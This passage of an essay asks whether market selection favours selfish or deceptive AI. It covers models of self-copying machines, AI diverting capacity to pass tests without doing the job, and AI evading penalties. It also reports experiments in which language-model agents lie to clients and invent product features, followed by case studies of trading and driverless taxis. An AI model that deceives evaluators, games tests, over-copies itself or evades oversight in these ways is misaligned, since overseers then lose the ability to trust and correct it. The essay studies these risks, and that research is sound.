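Halving the number of extra copies halves a machine's advantage but cuts its risk of exposure to a quarter. A machine that makes few enough extra copies therefore always gains more from them than it loses through exposure. More accurate readings don't remove the problem. If $a$ were 0.01, buyers would catch type 1.01 half the time and wipe it out, but type 1.0001 would still spread. Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient equilibrium is unstable however small the noise is, and that the equilibrium without consumer goods is again the only stable one.

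The proof requires the likelihood of an error to fall smoothly to zero as the error approaches its maximum size in either direction. If every error between −0.1 and 0.1 were equally likely, a machine with 1% extra copies would have a 5% chance of being caught. Every machine that made extra copies would then die out, provided buyers scrapped all the machines they caught. Measurement errors usually become rarer as they get larger, so this exception limits the theorem but doesn't make it irrelevant.

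### Copying, repair and recall

Ely and Szentes prove these results only for an economy in which machines install their own code on their successors, nobody repairs or recalls software, no regulator inspects it, and time is unlimited. Other models and simple arithmetic suggest each of these features matters a good deal.

Developers currently decide what goes into the next AI model, and their changes can outweigh selection, as in the earlier Price equation example. If retraining removes the trait from one copy in 100, each type 1.01 machine leaves an average of $1.01 \times 0.99 = 0.9999$ over-copiers, so the type stops spreading.

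However, selection doesn't require every copy to be exact. In Harris's model, AIs design successors that may be quite unlike themselves, while people decide how much computing each one gets. If every AI has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, and fitness has an upper limit, the population still reaches its highest possible fitness. If AIs gain computing by deceiving their human evaluators as well as by being capable, selection favours both deception and capability. Harris suggests replacing human judgement with objective criteria. That should help against AIs that deceive their evaluators, but it may do less to prevent over-copying, because the readings in Ely and Szentes's model are already objective and still let small deviations through.

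Firms could stop over-copying without identifying which machines do it, by reinstalling the original software on machines chosen at random. Repairing one in 100 machines every generation is just enough to stop type 1.01. Stopping type 1.5 would require repairing more than a third of machines, but a machine that makes 50% too many copies is easy to spot. Noisy prices can therefore remove large deviations while random repairs remove small ones. Repair works only if the original software is sound, because reinstalling a version that over-copies makes things worse.

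Software also has an advantage over the machines in the model, because exact copies can carry the same version number. A digital fingerprint computed from the code changes whenever the code does, so buyers can detect an alteration even if they can't tell what it does. They can also pool their readings for each version. The average of 10,000 independent readings has about a hundredth of the typical error of a single reading, which would be enough to expose type 1.01 in the example. Identifying which version a machine runs is much easier than understanding its behaviour, and it may be enough for a recall.

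Repair can also favour helpful AI directly. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) model AI systems that can either help people or put all their resources into copying themselves. Copies of the same AI share code and infrastructure, so a fault can affect them all at once, and people then choose which ones to restore. Helping people slows an AI's growth in normal times but improves its chances of being restored after such a failure.

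How much helpfulness survives depends heavily on whether people restore the right systems. Suppose helping costs an AI 10% of the resources it would use to replicate, and a shared failure happens in one generation out of 50. Lo and Zhao's formula gives these results:

- If people always restore helpful copies and never selfish ones, selection favours AI that helps 20% of the time.
- If they are 90% accurate, it favours helping about 8% of the time.
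- If they are less than about 86% accurate, it favours no help at all.
- If the AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as people can, it favours no help even when people are perfectly accurate.

Rewards in normal times are more powerful. At 90% accuracy, an extra payment worth 12.5% of an AI's normal growth is enough for selection to favour helping all the time. An ordinary price does much the same, and again requires buyers to know what they are paying for. Lo and Zhao also show that if AI becomes very abundant and can grow without people, selection can favour some helpfulness but too little for people to survive.

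### What a regulator could add

A regulator might succeed where buyers fail, using the same noisy readings. In equilibrium, buyers believe that all machines are ordinary, so they pay full price whenever an ordinary machine could have produced the reading. In the example where $a$ is 0.1, suppose a rule made firms scrap every machine with a reading above 1.08. That would destroy 2% of ordinary machines but 4.5% of type 1.01 machines. Even with their extra copying, type 1.01 machines would decline by about 1.6% per generation relative to ordinary machines. Type 1.001 machines would also die out, but very slowly.

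No buyer has much reason to follow this rule voluntarily, because nearly all the machines it destroys are good and over-copiers are too rare at first to do any one buyer much harm. If all firms follow it, everyone benefits in the long run, though this requires making about 2% more machines. Ely and Szentes don't consider such a rule, but their assumptions suggest that prices fail partly because nobody gets paid to stop a rare type from spreading.

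The rule assumes that machines can't learn to hide their extra copies. Lo and Zhao study what happens when people penalise AI they judge to be selfish, but judge imperfectly. Weak penalties leave selfishness profitable, while very strong ones can make looking compliant or evading control more profitable than complying. Only penalties in between favour genuine compliance. An inspector who examines the code could avoid some of this problem, since even a small deviation might show up there, but would need an understanding of AI that buyers lack.

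### How long the process would take

An economy could remain at a stable equilibrium but may take a very long time to reach it. Lo and Zhao put an AI generation, one cycle of training and deployment, at three months to a year. Type 1.01 machines that nobody detects double in number in about 70 generations, or 17 to 70 years. In the example where $a$ is 0.1, doubling takes about 140 generations if buyers scrap the machines they catch.

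In this example, making the readings ten times more accurate makes the spread about a hundred times slower. When $a$ is 0.01, the fastest-growing over-copier needs almost 14,000 generations to double, which is at least 3,400 years. Ely and Szentes's theorem still holds, because something harmful would eventually spread, but developers would almost certainly have replaced the technology by then.

Without any monitoring, the danger could arrive much sooner. Type 2 machines, which make two copies per generation, would grow from one in 1,000 machines to about half in ten generations. That is between two and a half and ten years, or far less if the software can copy itself without a new round of training. Over any realistic period, the difference between fairly good monitoring and none therefore matters more than the difference between perfect and nearly perfect monitoring, even though the theorem's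 conclusion is the same for all imperfect monitoring.

### Costs, contracts and wages

In Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Tyler Cowen, who had asked for a formal model of Hendrycks's argument, welcomed this model and proposed several changes. One is to drop constant returns to scale, the assumption that twice as many machines with twice as much electricity produce twice as much output. Rising costs would make it harder for machines to reproduce. The fixed supply of electricity already limits their total number, though. If costs rose equally for all types, there would be fewer machines, but type 1.01 would still outgrow type 1.

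Cowen also points out that people in the model can do little except destroy a bad machine once they detect it, and he again suggests using contracts. Because these machines run fixed code, the contracts would have to bind their sellers. A seller might promise a refund if a machine's copies turned out to over-copy. This would help if the fault became easier to see over time, for example if somebody counted the copies in each family. Finally, Cowen suggests that mutant machines might reproduce at the expense of other machines instead of people, which would give the owners of those other machines a reason to resist.

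Prices can also restrain a misaligned AI without anyone identifying it as misaligned, if the AI cares about its firm's profits. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms that each give computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent values the firm's profit but also a score from some unauthorised task, such as passing tests without doing the real job. When agents divert a lot of capacity to such tasks, firms have less useful AI work to combine with human labour, so they want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make the remaining AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to divert less.

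This effect can fail when diversion also makes a disaster more likely. A disaster would destroy profits but leave the agent's score untouched, so a higher risk makes useful work less attractive. One of Pinter's examples has two stable outcomes with the same technology and preferences. In the first, agents divert about 3% of capacity and the chance of a disaster that destroys 99% of output is roughly 14%. In the second, they divert about 87% and the chance is roughly 99%. When Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values, their central answers led to a single outcome with fairly little diversion, but those answers are guesses.

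In Pinter's model, firms can also pay for checks that make diversion less attractive. If all firms check more, useful output and wages rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and cancels part of the benefit. People can still gain if firms shift some spending from AI capacity to checking. Type 1.01 machines are very different from Pinter's agents because they follow their code regardless of profit, so the wage effect offers little protection against hidden self-copying.

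### When machines check one another

Transparency might still be useful after people have lost control, if AI agents can inspect each other. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) imagines AI farmers that grow either barley or hops and must trade to make beer. Each farmer decides how much beer to give to humans and how much to invest in new farms. Giving beer to humans slows a farmer's expansion, so selfish farmers take over unless something holds them back.

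Farmers could hold back selfish farmers by refusing to trade with them. Suppose sharers give humans half their beer and trade only with other sharers. If 90% of farmers are sharers, a sharer finds a partner 90% of the time and invests half its beer, or 0.45 units on average. A selfish farmer invests everything but finds a partner only 10% of the time, so it invests 0.1 units on average and grows more slowly. If only half of farmers are sharers, a sharer invests 0.25 and a selfish farmer 0.5. The boycott works only while sharers make up more than two-thirds of the population.

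Chassang finds that unconditional generosity disappears quickly and that boycotts preserve sharing for longer but eventually collapse. Farmers that share and boycott only when enough others do the same last longest, because they don't sacrifice themselves once they are in the minority. These results depend on farmers seeing each other's principles before they trade. A selfish farmer that could pass as a sharer would be able to trade with the sharers and still keep all its beer. Chassang's farmers therefore need much the same transparency as Ely and Szentes's buyers.

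### Looking for over-copying in real markets

The closest thing to a type 1.01 machine today might be an AI that influences which AI people use next. For example, a coding agent might build a customer-service program and choose which company's model will run it. Auditors could give agents from different developers the same tasks and count how often each one picks a model from its own family when a rival's would be cheaper or better. If agents rarely choose which model to use, or don't favor their own family, the theoretical model doesn't yet describe this market. Growth in an AI's number of copies wouldn't by itself be evidence of this bias, since good products also spread.

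Small biases are hard to detect, much as they are in the theorem. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an agent picks its own family 60% of the time instead of 50%, a tester needs about 390 choices from the agent and as many from an unbiased one. Detecting a rate of 51% takes about 39,000 from each. A single customer may never see that many, but a regulator or a large cloud provider could collect them quickly for a popular model.

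A further test would measure whether prices respond to bias. Researchers could add biases of 1%, 5% or 20% to coding agents, then have consenting companies bid for them after seeing the performance records that buyers normally get. If bids fell enough to cover the damage even at 1%, prices would be accounting for small biases. If they fell at 20% but not at 1%, the market would look more like Ely and Szentes's noisy case. The simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues built can test how selection acts on a trait nobody pays for, but it can't show what real buyers notice.

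Researchers would also have to track the bias across later versions, since ordinary retraining might remove it faster than it spreads. If retraining almost never removed it, and developers increasingly let AI agents choose and build their own successors, even an unnoticed 1% advantage would keep compounding.

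## What simulated markets of AI agents select for

Ely and Szentes's self-copying machines are theoretical. To measure which traits spread, other researchers have run small markets in which real language models do the selling.

Not all of these experiments test selection. Suppose the AIs that handle companies' invoices become ruder to suppliers on average. Under selection, no copy changes its behaviour, but companies using rude copies prosper while those using polite ones close. Under training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, which makes it ruder. Under self-revision, the AI reviews its last negotiation and rewrites its own instructions. In the Price equation, training and self-revision both belong to the redesign term. Hendrycks's prediction that selection will favour selfish AI gets direct support only from experiments in which some agents multiply and others disappear.

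### Twenty agents selling arithmetic

Pilgrim and colleagues ran an experiment of that kind in which twenty agents answered arithmetic problems such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). The agents all used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions that tell a model how to behave. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. In one market, the researchers fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine for errors, but agents paid one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote.

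An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The researchers then picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, had Claude rewrite its prompt "with variation", and gave the new prompt to a replacement agent. Nobody told the agents or the rewriting model the payment rules, and the agents got no feedback, so they could not plan around the rules.

The rules were harsh. At the start, agents got 37% of answers right, so in the market with fines they lost about 215 units a round and could expect to last about five rounds. They needed 80% accuracy to break even. In the market with token charges, they had to keep answers to 100 tokens, and the average was 309. The averages over ten runs were:

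| Condition | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 25 | Tokens, round 1 | Tokens, round 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral: no payments, random replacement | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The neutral condition shows what rewriting does without selection. Each round, the researchers removed two agents at random and replaced them with altered copies of other random agents. Accuracy rose to 67%, although with only ten runs this could be chance. If the rise is real, Claude's rewrites tended to make the prompts more thorough, and selection caused only part of the improvement in the market with fines, where accuracy ended 27 percentage points above the neutral condition. In the market with token charges, accuracy ended 57 points below the neutral condition, so selection more than cancelled any tendency towards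 thoroughness.

When errors were heavily penalized, the surviving prompts included "Double-check your calculations". They included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory" when agents were charged heavily for tokens. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

### Why accuracy fell when errors were free

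Language models do hard arithmetic more reliably when they write out the steps, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was nearly as strong in the neutral condition, so it comes from the model and not from the market. A charge that favoured short answers therefore also removed the working that made answers accurate.

A market therefore selects for the qualities it pays for and may destroy others. Accuracy in this experiment was easy to observe, unlike the hidden self-copying in Ely and Szentes's model, but nobody paid for it. When the researchers made quality profitable, the same cycle of bankruptcy and copying produced far better agents. These results fit Boudry and Friederich's view that the outcome depends on who sets the criteria, but they also show that people who set the criteria can get a result they never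 wanted.

The agents that evolved under fines wrote 283 more tokens per answer than those that evolved under token charges, and their accuracy was 84 percentage points higher. By a rough calculation, at one unit per token, the extra tokens are worth buying if an error costs more than about 337 units. A market that charged for tokens and also fined errors 500 units might therefore have kept its agents accurate. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing such mixed incentives.

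Most customers would soon abandon a calculator that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the collapse is a better guide to work that buyers can't or don't check. It also doesn't show which traits go with respect for the law, which matters most here. If AI that respects the law also tends to be more reliable, selection for reliability would spread lawful AI even if buyers didn't look for it, but if such AI tends to be slower, selection for speed would remove it.

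### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied training instead of selection. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the winner. In the results below, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

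They tested the trained models on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to flag harmful content. A model that was no better than its untrained version would win 50% of the time:

| Task | Model | Wins against untrained version | Type of harm | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
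| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harm usually rose, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. But the paper's abstract makes the effect sound larger than it was. Its "188.6% more disinformation" is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of Qwen's posts. For sales and elections, the abstract also pairs the gain from one training run with the harm from another, while each row above comes from a single run. Llama gained attention on social media while spreading less disinformation, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

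Dishonesty also explains little of the commercial gain. If every sales pitch flagged in the trained Llama won its contest, and would otherwise have had an even chance, those pitches would account for only 1.3 of the 5.9 percentage points that Llama gained. A developer who filtered them out could keep most of the benefit, provided that GPT-4o caught most of the false pitches. So the bargain in the paper's title looks avoidable, at least for sales.

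Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). But they judged only the text, whereas a customer who bought a watch because of one pitch's invented "silicone" case could return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabrication in ways their simulated audience didn't.

The side effects also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the simulated people's biographies with demographic profiles, training still raised win rates. Relative to their starting levels, misrepresentation rose by an average of 18% and populist rhetoric by 19%. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

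Training can also improve agents' conduct when developers aim it at the problem. In *Agent Bazaar* (2026), firms run by AI agents and selling the same product failed to avoid destructive price wars. Agents trained to stabilise the market did better than leading models.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bid against each other for contracts in 50 invented scenarios. In one, a client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, while a senior one needs 10 days but charges at least $6,500. Neither can honestly promise to meet the client's terms. GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say, while another copy of GPT-4o compares their statements with the truth.

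The agent reviewed a single session and then rewrote its own instructions. When the six models had no explicit permission to lie, their win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%. The share of their turns containing a falsehood rose from 36–64% to 48–78%. But even before any rewriting, the models said something false in 84–94% of sessions, so competition made an existing habit worse.

The gain in win rates is harder to interpret because an agent could have improved its win rate a good deal just by becoming acceptable to the client. In the initial contests, the two bidders' win rates added up to 12% or less, so the client seems to have rejected both most of the time. In the longer debates that Ying and colleagues also ran, by contrast, one bidder always won.

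Ying and colleagues also told some agents to win without lying, warning that getting caught would ruin their reputation. On a smaller set of ten scenarios, one of these agents, using Gemini, won every contest. But it made false statements in about 40% of its turns, and it made more separate false claims per session than agents without this instruction. The instruction didn't produce honesty, so the result doesn't show how an honest bidder would have done.

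Despite the word "evolving" in the title, no agent multiplied or went out of business. The results show that a model can learn to mislead a client who has no way to check, but not that misleading agents would displace honest ones in a market where the client eventually finds out, for example when a website is delivered a week late.

### When cooperation and restraint spread

An earlier experiment did remove losing agents, and cooperation grew in some runs. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, had 12 agents play a game in which one agent gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. All the agents end up richer if they all give, but each can do better in the short run by keeping what it has. Agents could see how the recipient and its earlier partners had recently behaved. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and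 new agents wrote their strategies after reading the survivors' advice. This continued for ten generations.

Cooperation grew in three of five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, declined in all five with GPT-4o, and didn't grow reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash. The Claude runs in which cooperation grew began with average donations of 50–54%, and the other two began with 44% and 47%, so a small difference at the start may have mattered a lot. Claude's cooperation also grew less when agents could see only one step of history instead of three, which suggests that reputation helped.

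The rules were the same for all the models, so competition alone didn't determine the outcome. But selection may not explain all of Claude's success. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they read. Vallinder and Hughes couldn't separate the effect of this tendency from that of selection, because they didn't have a neutral condition like the one Pilgrim and colleagues later used. Cooperation among AIs also isn't always good for people, since competing sellers can cooperate to raise prices.

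Competitive pressure can make individual agents more harmful even when selection favours restraint. In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), ten models chose memes to post for upvotes. Harmful memes could earn the most, but moderators might remove them. When told that their survival depended on their earnings, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by 15 percentage points on average. Yet in a tournament between them, the three that chose harmful memes least often took the top three places. If the researchers had replaced the losers with copies of the winners, restraint would probably have spread.

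Sakib and colleagues set the rewards to make harmful memes lose out on average, so the tournament doesn't show that real platforms punish harm. The two agents in last place also used fairly small models, which may have played badly for other reasons. Agents chose harmful memes 63% of the time just after a removal and 35% of the time otherwise. Sakib and colleagues conclude that punishment didn't deter the agents, but the agents that posted the most harmful memes also had the most removals, which could produce the same gap.

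Other experiments add reputation and law, which the bidding contest lacked. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that AI merchants under competitive pressure invented product features in 63–80% of listings despite instructions to be honest. The researchers then lowered a merchant's rating when it drew more complaints than an honest seller would get by mistake. This protected customers even from merchants that kept lying, because low-rated merchants sold less. Merchants became much more honest when a lower rating also triggered a reminder to reconsider what they were doing.

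In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026), four AI experts sold services to four AI customers who couldn't judge what they needed. Liability solved this problem in a single round of trading. But the experts were told they were legally obliged to fix the customer's problem, and the experiment restricted their choices where necessary, which is closer to a perfectly enforced law than to a supplier having to sue.

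Misconduct can also persist without clear evidence that it increases profits. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents running rival vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. They classed 12.6% as misaligned, mostly for false claims, although the agents' instructions didn't encourage this. Agents were more likely to send such an email after receiving one, but the emails became less common as the year went on. Models that earned more when running a business alone were neither more nor less likely to send them. Li and colleagues didn't test whether misleading emails increased the sender's profits, which is what would make the habit spread.

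### Testing human oversight in a simulated market

None of these experiments pits companies with human reviewers against companies without them. They also use simple tasks and mostly artificial buyers. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that economic simulations often involve only two agents following fixed rules. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes the closest result on oversight, a simulated auction in which regulatory oversight reduced collusion. This is evidence that watching traders can change their behaviour, but it doesn't show whether a company that pays for its own supervision loses business.

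Researchers could test this by adding reviewers to Pilgrim and colleagues' design. Twenty companies would process invoices with the same AI model. Ten would start with a human clerk who approves every payment, and ten would let the AI pay without approval. Customers would choose between them on price, speed and past mistakes. When a company ran out of money, a copy of a profitable one would replace it and keep the same approach to oversight, with a small chance of switching. The simulation in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (2026), which tracks market share and lets users adapt to the agents, could supply the customers, but results from real people spending real money would be more convincing.

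The most important thing to vary is who pays for mistakes. If review costs $4 and the error rate is 2%, as in the earlier example, and each error causes $1,000 of harm, supervised companies should spread when companies bear all the harm, because review gains them $11 per invoice. They should decline when companies bear a tenth of the harm, because review then costs them a net $2.50 per invoice.

Simple arithmetic can't predict whether customers would pay extra for supervision, whether clerks would stay alert or how the AI would change. If the AI's prompts also varied and passed from company to company, selection might favour prompts that lead to fewer mistakes, or to mistakes that look convincing enough for a clerk to approve. The researchers would therefore need to record the AI's errors before review, the errors that got through and the harm to outsiders, as well as the number of supervised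 companies.

They would also need a neutral condition and many runs. If two of the 20 companies closed at random each round for 25 rounds, chance alone would typically move the supervised share about 24 percentage points away from half. An average shift would have to be at least about 20 points to be detected reliably with ten runs, or about seven points with 100 runs.

Running the same market with a weaker and a stronger AI model would test Branwen's argument directly. If he is right, supervised companies should lose ground as the model improves, even when companies pay for all their own mistakes.

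## Where people have been removed from the loop, and where they have stayed

Four markets offer a rougher test of Branwen's argument than a simulation would, but one with real customers and losses. Share traders, driverless taxi companies, software developers and hospitals have each had to decide how closely a person should check a machine's work. If competition alone removes people, we would expect companies to drop the checks early, often before the machine is reliable, and companies that keep them to lose business.

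### Share trading after Knight Capital

People used to trade shares face to face on a trading floor or by telephone. In the United States, computers that match orders automatically have mostly replaced both methods, and firms that trade by algorithm have overtaken the human dealers who used to buy and sell on request, according to Mahoney and Rauterberg in *The Regulation of Trading Markets*. Competition drove much of this change, because a trader who reacts late gets a worse price. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also contributed in 2005 by adopting Regulation NMS, which stops trading venues from ignoring a better price elsewhere, but only if traders can get that price automatically. An exchange that relied on people to answer each order lost this protection.

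The New York Stock Exchange kept people on its trading floor after most of its trading became electronic. Just before the COVID-19 pandemic, about 80% of its trading volume was electronic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange's Trading Floor*. Its market makers, who must keep trading in their assigned stocks fair and orderly, still worked partly by hand. When the exchange closed its floor in 2020, trading continued entirely electronically. It later reopened the floor, so it evidently saw some value in having people there even though it could operate without them.

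Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, shows what can go wrong. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to Knight's order router, a program that split up customers' orders and sent them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the code that signaled to this function that an order was complete, and never retested the function. In July 2012, a technician installing new code missed one of eight servers. The new code reused the switch that had once turned on the old function, and on the missed server the switch still turned that function on.

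On 1 August 2012, one of Knight Capital's order-routing servers began sending orders and didn't stop. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and lost over $460 million. The router was ordinary software that followed fixed rules, so the case shows problems with speed and supervision, not with what an AI might learn to do.

Nobody at Knight approved individual orders, but the company relied on people to watch the results. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, gave no automatic warnings and lagged when trading was heavy. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off the old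 function on those servers too.

The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop the orders. The company ended up with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If these grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit in under a second, so only a machine could have reacted fast enough to prevent the damage. A human on the loop with a clear warning and an off switch could still have limited it, since shutting down the router after five minutes would have prevented about eight-ninths of the trades.

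Knight bore most of the cost. It needed $400 million in new cash to stay solvent, according to Arnold & Porter's *SEC Makes Cybersecurity Mandatory for Securities Exchanges* (2014). Its parent company merged with a rival, GETCO, the following July. Knight's trades also helped move the prices of 75 stocks by more than 5%, so some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones.

Knight broke the SEC's market access rule, which was adopted in 2010 and already in force. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits, and a broker's chief executive must certify those controls every year. In the first enforcement action under the rule, Knight paid $12 million, less than 3% of what it had already lost, and had to hire an independent consultant (SEC, 2013).

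In 2014 the SEC added Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges and certain other key market participants to have stronger technical controls (SEC, 2014). These organizations must correct failures promptly, report them, and have objective reviewers check their compliance every year. According to SIFMA's *SEC Open Meeting on Regulation SCI*, the SEC's chair pointed to earlier safeguards, such as circuit breakers that halt trading across the market and kill switches at exchanges.

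These measures require fast automated checks on orders, and people to set the limits and answer for the system. They don't bring back human approval of orders. Knight suffered severe competitive losses because it lacked a working automatic stop, not because it lacked staff approving every order by hand, which its rivals didn't have either.

### Taxis without a driver

Driverless taxi companies usually begin with an employee behind the wheel who can take over. Waymo, the largest American operator, then lets its own employees ride with nobody in the driver's seat, and later opens the service to the public. It returns to an earlier stage when the equipment changes. In July 2026, while preparing to remove the driver in four new cities, it was testing a new vehicle model with a specialist on board.

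Waymo saves far more by removing drivers than it would by removing its remote assistance agents. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026 about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, which provided over 400,000 rides a week. That is about 1.8 minutes of agent time per ride, which would cost about 88 cents at a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour. The vehicles drove about ten miles per ride, including miles without passengers, so a driver on the same wage, averaging 15 miles an hour, would cost about $20 a ride.

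The remote agents don't drive or continuously watch the cars. A car requests help when its software is uncertain how to proceed, and it can reject the advice it gets. This is weaker oversight than having a human on the loop, because the AI controls when a person looks. The person can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

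Markey's office asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say. Tesla did disclose that its staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. In California, Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, about four per 100 rides, according to state regulator data reported in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was roughly one stop every 200 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, but they show no clear decline in the cars' need for help.

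Waymo also needs permission from the state. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) and the Public Utilities Commission share authority over driverless cars. In August 2026, the commission let Waymo expand across the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Less than three weeks later, Waymo began opening its service to the public in San Diego, so it seems to have been ready and waiting for approval.

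#### What happened to Cruise

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), lost its permission to operate driverless cars. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and fled. The impact knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car failed to detect her underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet (Local News Matters, *Cruise fined $500K for filing false report about driverless car*, 2024). A driver in the Cruise car might have realised where she was, though a human driver had caused the first collision.

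The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It judged the vehicles unsafe for the public and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). It also found that Cruise had failed to tell officials about the attempt to pull over. But it left in place Cruise's permit to test cars with a safety driver, so the company could keep testing with a human back in the loop.

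The city had wanted stricter conditions from the start, and had asked the utilities commission to require driverless cars to meet safety requirements before allowing them to expand, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). One state agency allowed an expansion that another stopped within months. So requiring permission didn't guarantee that every public body was satisfied with the evidence of safety.

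Cruise replaced its leaders and laid off about a quarter of its staff, Fortune (2024) reported. It later admitted giving federal safety investigators a false record and agreed to pay $500,000 (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). The fine was tiny compared with the nearly $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise since 2016 (IoT World Today, *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*). In December 2024, GM stopped funding the taxis, citing increasing competition and the time and money needed to scale up (GM, 2024).

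GM didn't mention the accident when it explained the closure, so we can't tell how much the accident contributed. But losing more than a year of progress would have made it harder to re-enter a competitive market. The pedestrian was injured, and Cruise's employees and owner bore much of the commercial cost. Most of that cost came from losing permission and trust, and very little came from the fine.

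#### Waymo and Tesla in 2026

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo calculates that they had about three crashes causing serious injury or death, 95% fewer than the 58 it estimates average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. A count as small as three could easily have been somewhat higher or lower by chance, but even allowing for that, the reduction would be at least 85% if the human estimate is right. There were 82% fewer crashes causing any injury.

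Waymo calculated these figures itself, but it used crash reports that it must file with the federal government, and it publishes enough detail for others to repeat the analysis. Human drivers report a smaller share of their crashes than Waymo does, and Waymo corrects for this only in the figure for all injuries. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The evidence is strong for those roads but much weaker elsewhere.

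Waymo has expanded quickly on this record. Its service had reached 14 cities by September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*), and in October it added nearly 250 square miles across five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). In California, its cars provided 1.53 million rides in September, 50% more than a year earlier. They had 201 collisions of any kind in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, even though they drove 18% further.

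Waymo lost some business by holding back. It stopped driving on freeways for more than two months in mid-2026, and Hubbard thinks this may explain a dip in its California rides. Weekly rides fell from about 315,000 in June to an average of 288,000 in July and August, then reached a record of 357,000 in September, after freeway service had begun to return. The pause also shows that people still control the fleet as a whole, even though nobody supervises each journey.

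Tesla has removed its in-car monitors with much less public evidence. Its Austin taxis appeared to be running without them in August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). By early September, they had driven a million miles unsupervised, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). Human drivers would have only about 0.2 serious crashes over a million miles, at the rate Waymo uses for comparison. Tesla would need some 14 million miles without a serious crash for us to be 95% confident that its cars were safer than human drivers by this measure.

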